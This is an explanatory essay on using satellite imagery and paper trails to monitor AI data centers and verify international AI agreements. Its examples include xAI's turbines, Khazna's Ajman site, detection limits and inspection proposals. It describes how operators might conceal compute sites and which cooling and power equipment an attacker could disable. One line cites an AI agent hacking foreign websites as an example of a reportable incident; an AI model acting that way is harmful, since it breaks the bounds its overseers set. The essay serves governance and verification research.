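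Satellite images show that turbines left the xAI site, but not why. The Federation's study concludes that the images prove xAI responded to complaints, but xAI also needed the turbines less. In May, the local utility said it was supplying the site with 150 MW and expected to add another 150 MW in the fall. The complaints and the threat of a lawsuit probably still sped up the removal, since they drew attention to turbines that the county had been willing to leave alone.

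The NAACP and a local group appealed the county's decisions. In December 2025 the local air pollution board heard arguments for seven hours, and several members expressed concern about how the county had handled the turbines. But the board dismissed the appeals as moot, so it never decided whether the county's exemption was valid.

The Law Center also cites a study, based on NASA satellite data and reported by TIME, that found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide in the area after xAI arrived. The turbines may have contributed, but traffic, weather and other industry also affect nitrogen dioxide, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate these causes when the increase is so small.

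### Across the Mississippi border

In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the state's environmental regulator wrote that month that it understood the turbines there would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The NAACP says xAI began installing them on August 1. The first public sign of them came in November, when neighbors complained about the noise. Satellite images could have revealed the turbines earlier, but apparently nobody outside the company and the government was looking.

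The NAACP sued in April 2026. Its *Complaint* (2026) explains that under the Clean Air Act, a plant of this kind needs a permit before construction if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. Because the test depends on what the equipment could emit, outsiders can apply it by counting the turbines and identifying the models, without knowing how often they run. The complaint put the potential emissions of 27 turbines at more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 63 tons each, so four average turbines would be enough to require a permit.

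In May the NAACP's lawyers said that xAI had added six turbines, for a total of 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, according to the market-data firm Cleanview, which itself counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. By October the figure was 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because xAI kept adding turbines and a satellite image may include some that are not yet connected. But the satellite images showed far more turbines than the plaintiffs knew about when they asked the court for an emergency order in May.

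The legal argument was again about whether the turbines were exempt. In January 2026 the EPA had said in a new rule that a turbine on a trailer can still be "stationary." The Law Center treats this as proof that such turbines need permits. The law firm Greenberg Traurig is more cautious, noting in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that the EPA wrote the rule for emission standards and that the two sides may disagree about whether it also applies to construction permits.

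In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the EPA had already rejected the NAACP's legal theory, and it submitted a Pentagon declaration that the military relied on xAI's model. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but refused to dismiss it. On October 30 she rejected xAI's request for dismissal and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. That ruling removed xAI's main defense but was not a final judgment. By early November she had not decided whether to order xAI to stop using the turbines. The company has told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

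Little has changed at the site so far. The state regulator says it is not a party to the case and the ruling doesn't bind it (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). It had already let xAI run some of the turbines for five months beyond their original 12-month limit because the permanent ones were late. In July the company said it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). In November the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

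Another violation in Southaven would probably have been easy to see from orbit. The xAI affiliate had begun construction without the permits that Mississippi requires to keep dirt and chemicals out of streams. The construction covered about 30 acres, which is about 1,200 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Work on one of the two properties appeared to have started around the beginning of 2026, but the regulator learned of the construction only at a meeting with the company in July. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day, and the company has told investors that it may have to pay up to $6.1 million.

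### A power estimate for Colossus 1

The Federation's study also used Colossus 1 to check Epoch's method of estimating power from cooling equipment. The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The study describes this range as consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW.

This is a weak test, because the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. A site of 210 MW or 490 MW would have passed too. The published figure may also be the wrong one for comparison, because it matches the 300 MW that xAI had requested from the local utility, and the site could also draw power from its own turbines. The result makes an error as large as the one at Khushab unlikely, but an analyst could not use it to tell whether xAI had exceeded a limit of, say, 350 MW.

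The study made a narrower estimate from the site's substations. In July 2024 the utility had marked two of them on a Google Earth image, an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. A satellite image from October 2025 showed a third about as large as the planned one, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This agrees with the additional 150 MW that the utility had announced for the site in May 2025, but because that figure was already public, the estimate was not a blind prediction. The method also depended on knowing the capacity of a similar substation nearby.

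### Steel in Ajman

Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman on October 15, 2024. It was to have 20 data halls of 5 MW each and cover 100,000 square meters. Khazna said it had already broken ground.

That claim was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the start of a paved road. Images from May 2024 show only two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, so an analyst who came across them would have had little reason to suspect a data center.

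On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation's study compares this with the following images:

- **April 3:** Workers had not finished laying the foundations, and much of the eastern part was still bare ground.
- **May 28 and June 10:** Pale material, probably concrete slabs, was going down over a dark layer that may have been asphalt or waterproofing.
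- **August 22:** Thin metal supports stood on much of the foundation, but the easternmost part was still exposed.
- **November 13:** The roof was well advanced.

The study relies mainly on the April 3 image to reject Khazna's claim, but that image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so the later images are better evidence. If workers were still covering the foundation in late May and June, the frame of the whole building could not have been complete in April. If the metal supports were the steel structures, they were still only nearly complete in August, four months after the announcement.

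Khazna may not have meant the visible supports when it referred to "steel structures," as the study acknowledges. The phrase could mean steel parts that had been made but not yet put up, or the frame of only one section. Either reading could make the announcement true, although most readers would have pictured a standing frame. The images rule out the ordinary meaning of the claim, but they can't show whether Khazna was trying to mislead anyone. The study suggests that the announcement was either optimistic or timed to make the project look ahead of schedule, but it offers no direct evidence of the motive.

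Khazna's schedule was easier to check because it gave dates. In October 2024 the company said that the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months, or by about January 2026. In its April 2025 update, Khazna moved the completion of only an "initial project phase" to December 2026, 15 months after the end of the quarter in which it had first promised to start operating. In August 2025 the building still had no complete frame.

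Khazna itself therefore disclosed the delay, in the same month that it overstated its progress on the steel. The images supported the later schedule, and so did industry experience. According to the study, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and December 2026 was 26 months after the first announcement. Someone who knew that range could have doubted the original date without buying any images.

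Epoch AI has used the delay at Ajman to help forecast when Stargate UAE, a similar but much larger data center being built for OpenAI, will open. One late project is little to base a forecast on, but it is probably a better guide than a developer's first announcement. The Federation's last image of Ajman is from November 2025, too early to show whether Khazna would meet its December 2026 date.

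## Where the nuclear comparison holds for AI and where it fails

The IAEA's board found Syria in noncompliance in 2011 for building a reactor without declaring it, and did not have to show that Syria had made any plutonium. Finding a data center does not show a similar violation, because no international agreement limits how many AI chips a country or company may own. The rules at issue in Memphis and Southaven concerned air pollution, not AI.

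A data center's purpose is harder to judge from satellite images than a nuclear site's. Even Natanz may have been lawful when the Institute published its pictures, but a secret reactor or enrichment plant has few uses, and one of them is making material for weapons. A data center full of AI chips would look the same from above whether it was training a dangerous model or answering homework questions.

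With a well-chosen rule, outsiders could monitor a data center more as they monitor a reactor. In Southaven, for example, outsiders could apply the Clean Air Act's test by counting turbines. If an agreement required countries to declare every data center above a certain power, an undeclared one would be a breach no matter what its chips were doing. But the draft agreements with numerical limits all cap the number of operations a developer may use to train a model, and nobody can count those operations from outside.

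### How small a site can be

Nobody could hide a data center the size of Abilene, but outsiders might miss a smaller one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, puts the smallest site they would notice at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 chips. Such a site fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those on a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, about 100 chips fit into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

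The 10 MW limit comes from a single test of a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher, wrote to recognize data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the program wasn't tested on any site between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort. They also warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if someone conceals it.

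The Federation of American Scientists was more pessimistic about searching. It mainly studied data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, and doubted that analysts could find even these without already knowing where they were. Both assessments could be right, because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country.

Whether sites below 10 MW matter depends on what an agreement prohibits. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, which is plausible in practice, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations a month. Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements that would prohibit training above a set number of operations, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A site with 1,000 chips, no more conspicuous than a hospital, could reach the lowest limit in a month, while a site with 10,000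 chips would need about eight years to reach the highest. Satellites could therefore help enforce a high limit but would be little help with a low one.

Developers can also split training across sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together.

Better chips will make the problem harder, because satellites detect cooling equipment and each megawatt will support more computing. Epoch AI puts Google's Omaha site at about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and its forecast for the third quarter of 2028 works out to about 2,290. If analysts still cannot find sites below 10 MW by then, each of those sites could have nearly three times today's computing capacity.

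### One hidden site among thousands

A search also produces false alarms, and their number depends on how many innocent buildings the analysts examine. Suppose that a group of candidate buildings includes exactly one hidden AI data center. The search method has a 95 percent chance of recognizing it, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent buildings. These rates are invented for illustration:

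- Among 1,000 buildings: 999 × 5% = about 50 false alarms
- Among 20,000 buildings: 19,999 × 5% = about 1,000 false alarms

A flagged building would have about a 2 percent chance of being the hidden site in the smaller search and about a 0.1 percent chance in the larger one. Despite the method's apparent accuracy, almost all the buildings it flags would be false positives, because only one of the many buildings searched is the hidden site.

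Both group sizes are realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Those numbers are old for such a fast-growing industry, and Pilz and Heim thought their count of the larger sites was probably too low. Under an agreement, analysts could cross declared data centers off the list, but they would have to add other buildings, such as cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

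Cooling towers would help narrow the search for data centers, but many other buildings have them. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. But the United States has millions of small commercial buildings, so 3 percent is still tens of thousands. An analyst would have to distinguish the rooftop units on these buildings from the taller equipment that a data center needs. Clymer's paper does not give a false-positive rate, which would help show how often a program can make this distinction.

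A second, independent test with the same error rates would reduce the 50 false alarms to two or three, and the 1,000 to about 50. It would also lower the chance of catching the hidden site to about 90 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, which they consider independent. The two are not fully independent, because a cryptocurrency mine can have both the large fans and the steady power use of an AI data center, so it could be wrongly flagged by both tests.

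Inspectors would then have to visit the remaining buildings. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban in early 1963, they discussed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven, as Mark Daley recounts in the defense publication War on the Rocks. At those rates, inspectors would need seven to seventeen years to visit 50 false alarms.

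Searches for nuclear sites varied just as much in difficulty. Hardly anything else in the Chinese desert had inflatable domes, so analysts looking for silos had few false alarms to rule out. Investigators who searched the Middle East for a large hall with three smaller buildings found a match, but it was a cotton mill. A search for small data centers would be more like the Middle East search.

### What stays indoors

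Even when analysts know where a data center is, images do not show which chips are inside, who uses them or what for. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha site. Epoch also acknowledges, in a passage that 404 Media quotes, that even a perfect analysis of a data center may leave the organization "in the dark about who uses it."

Nuclear analysts could not see inside Natanz or Yongbyon either, but they could rely more on physical limits. A reactor of a given power can make only so much plutonium in a year. A data center can also perform only so many operations, but Daley points out that more efficient algorithms let a developer achieve more with the same number. A training run that stays below a computing limit might one day produce a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent.

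Nuclear work also leaves traces. Uranium particles exposed hidden enrichment in Tehran, and inspectors still found some in Syria 17 years after the bombing. Training a model leaves no such residue, and the model is a file that the owner can copy or delete. An inspector who arrived a year later might find the same chips whether or not the owner had broken the rules. Someone would have to collect the evidence while the computers were running, for instance in logs that the operator cannot alter.

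No international body has the right to collect such evidence, and the United States and China have not agreed to create one. After Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council announced the same two measures but referred to AI instead of superintelligence, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and neither announcement provides for monitoring.

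On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

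The AI incident channel planned by the US and China would rely on each government to report its own country's incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home. He gave the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. A satellite could not detect that, so analysts who track data centers can contribute little to the arrangement as it stands.

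### Paper trails

In open societies, data center analysts have permits and financial reports. These are much better documents than nuclear analysts usually had, since countries did not apply for public permits to build secret enrichment plants.

Records of chip sales also help, playing somewhat the same role as the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of these as well, which would leave about a million, though this is a judgment rather than a count. A million chips would be enough for ten hidden sites with 100,000 each.

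Keeping a site out of documents doesn't always make it harder to see. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that an operator could avoid appearing in a utility's records by generating its own electricity, but when xAI did this in Memphis, the turbines gave its opponents something to photograph. Burying power lines, as Syria did at Al Kibar, would hide a site better.

The difference in documents could also distort the overall picture. Outsiders can say much more about an American data center than about Huawei's in Horinger, whereas nuclear analysts have mostly studied rivals of the United States. Because American companies leave more for analysts to check, readers might wrongly conclude that they are hiding more.

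### What verification proposals ask of satellites

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements give satellites a small role. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found that seven call for on-site inspectors and six for satellites. They divide verification into three tasks: watching known sites, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding sites that are already hidden. Satellites appear only under the third task. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, countries would need to search for hidden sites mainly when an agreement began.

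Scher and Thiergart would also rather track chips than rely on detecting secret data centers. Advanced chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them. Tracking them would require access to factories and data centers, so it is a job for governments.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, including security features built into chips, devices attached to them, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. It treats satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements to these layers. Lennart Heim, a co-author, had earlier doubted that images could do much to track computing power. According to the paper, operators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. Images have the advantage of being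 available now.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) is more optimistic about what countries could do soon. It concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware, though others would need major investment. An August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, relies mainly on people, proposing to send auditors into AI companies, which often already record employees' screens and log their experiments.

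The Federation gives outsiders a larger role, recommending that civil-society groups compare images with permits and company announcements, and that international organizations use images as one element of verification. It cites the IAEA's imagery unit as evidence that this works. But the IAEA uses images to decide where to send inspectors and what to ask about, so a group without inspectors gets less from the same images.

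A public list of large sites could still help, even if it is compiled before any agreement exists. Governments would have to declare their data centers at the start of an agreement, and anyone could compare the declarations with the list. If a government already knew from its spy satellites about an undeclared site on the list, it could cite the list without revealing what those satellites can see, much as Strategic Command did with public reports of China's silos.

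Daley warns that every increase in assurance may expose valuable information. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same details could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize computing power and which sites do military work. Filtering them out leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI may also one day draw conclusions from stored data that nobody could draw when the other side handed it over.

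Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos stay in one place and are fairly easy to recognize from outside. A fermenter may contain beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector can find out which only by entering a factory that may have legitimate secrets. An AI data center is visible from outside, like a silo, but its purpose is as hard to judge as a fermenter's.

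Satellite images mostly avoid Daley's problem because they show only what any buyer can see. For the same reason, they provide little assurance about what is happening inside a facility. However, Daley notes that someone could combine them with records of hiring, power use and chip shipments to work out a company's schedule for developing models.

### Blocked images, money and attacks

A group that monitors AI data centers from outside could lose access to images, its independence or the public's tolerance. Nuclear analysts have already lost access to images. Planet's restrictions on images in 2026 covered the Gulf states, so a monitor that relied on Planet could not have followed the construction of Stargate UAE that spring. Free Sentinel images would have shown a large new roof but not the fans that Epoch uses to estimate power.

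Governments might want similar limits at home. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* reports that Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 declaring data centers critical national security infrastructure. The order was meant to speed up permits, but officials could use the same description to justify asking companies to withhold images, and Planet's case showed that such voluntary requests can be open-ended.

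Image sellers may also do business with the companies that analysts want to check. Most of the images in the Federation's study of Ajman came from Google Earth, and Google owns some of the data centers that Epoch tracks. Google also received shares in Planet in 2017, when it sold its satellite business to Planet. None of this shows that anyone has withheld an image to protect an AI company. But if a seller's archive had a gap over a business partner's site, an analyst might be unable to tell whether the seller had withheld images for commercial reasons or clouds had blocked the view.

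The researchers' funding raises a similar concern. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) discloses support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Epoch's main donor also funds work on AI risk, and a fellowship on AI governance paid for the Federation's study, whose author had worked on Epoch's database. Such ties mean that some of the people best able to review this work helped produce it, although this doesn't make the findings wrong. By contrast, the well-informed critic who challenged the Institute's Khushab estimate worked for another organization and had no part in producing it.

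The most serious objection to publication is that it could help someone attack a data center. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Latitude Media calls this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Brookings adds that an attacker can shut down a large cluster by disabling its cooling equipment, transformers or generators. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) warns that data centers are becoming more valuable targets as government agencies come to depend on AI.

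Epoch's public maps label some of this equipment on sharp images. Brookings does not suggest that published maps helped Iran, which had its own satellite images. Owners also usually announce where large data centers are, so removing the locations from the maps would do little to stop a foreign military. The labels could be more useful to a lone attacker without an intelligence service, who may not be able to tell a transformer from a chiller.

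But other experts need the labels too, because they can catch a mistake like Epoch's at Fairwater only if they can see what Epoch thought it was looking at. As a compromise, the monitor could publish the count and dimensions of the equipment but give the labeled images only to reviewers. For sites in or near a war, it could also delay the images by two weeks, the period Sam Lair accepted for images of Iran. A delay would protect buildings less than aircraft, which can be moved, but it would keep an attacker from quickly checking the damage from a strike.

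### Practices for an independent monitor

The nuclear cases suggest some practical habits for a group that monitors data centers. The first image of Natanz was so useful because the centrifuge halls were still open pits. The group should therefore check free images of known and rumored sites every month, and buy a high-resolution one when foundations appear. It should also keep its own copies and have accounts with sellers in more than one country, since Planet's customers lost access to new images of Iran with little warning.

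Before searching a region, the monitor should test its method on several hundred buildings whose purpose it already knows, including warehouses, factories and cryptocurrency mines, and publish the number it gets wrong. Without such a test, nobody can say whether a search of 1,000 buildings would produce five false alarms or fifty. The Federation did something like this on a small scale when it compared the silo field at Ordos with a nearby wind farm.

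Before looking at a suspected site, analysts should also write down what would count against their theory. Otherwise they may treat missing equipment as suspicious at one site and innocent at another, as happened at Hasakah and Kangson. For example, an analyst who expects an AI data center to have a substation should decide in advance what the absence of one would mean.

At Khushab, the Institute measured the ring correctly but apparently misjudged what it was. An estimate therefore needs a separate error range at each step. A monitor should publish separate figures for cooling capacity, IT power and number of chips, and say which come from images and which from assumptions. It should also work out how its estimate would change if it had misidentified the main piece of equipment.

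Tips can help a monitor find a site, but the monitor should not adopt the tipster's account of what is there. The exiles who pointed to Natanz were wrong about its purpose, and they had a political interest in exposing secret sites. A rival company or a local opponent of a data center can have equally strong motives. After a tip, analysts should look for someone who has been inside. Krüger cleared the mill at Hasakah of suspicion by telephone, and data centers also have builders and equipment suppliers who could answer questions.

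Before publishing, the monitor should show its draft to an expert who is likely to disagree. If Kelley had seen the Parchin images first, the Institute might have avoided a public argument about supposed tarpaulins that he recognized as insulation. If the reviewer still disagrees, the report should say so.

The "deception" headline about North Korea's missile bases shows that a headline needs as much care as the analysis. A monitor reporting on a data center should state near the top which rule the site breaks, or that it breaks none. The monitor should also ask journalists to let it check their headlines, though they may refuse.

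Corrections should stay visible, like the one Acton published about Al Kibar. A database that changes every week should keep the earlier figures and record whether each change reflects new construction or a corrected mistake. Otherwise readers can't tell how accurate the monitor has been.

A monitor should expect the owners of hidden sites to read its reports and adapt, as North Korea did when it tried to hide its reactor's cooling line. If a group announces that it finds data centers by their fans, an owner who wants to hide one may put the fans indoors or choose a building that already has fans. The group should combine several signatures and keep testing whether the old ones still work.
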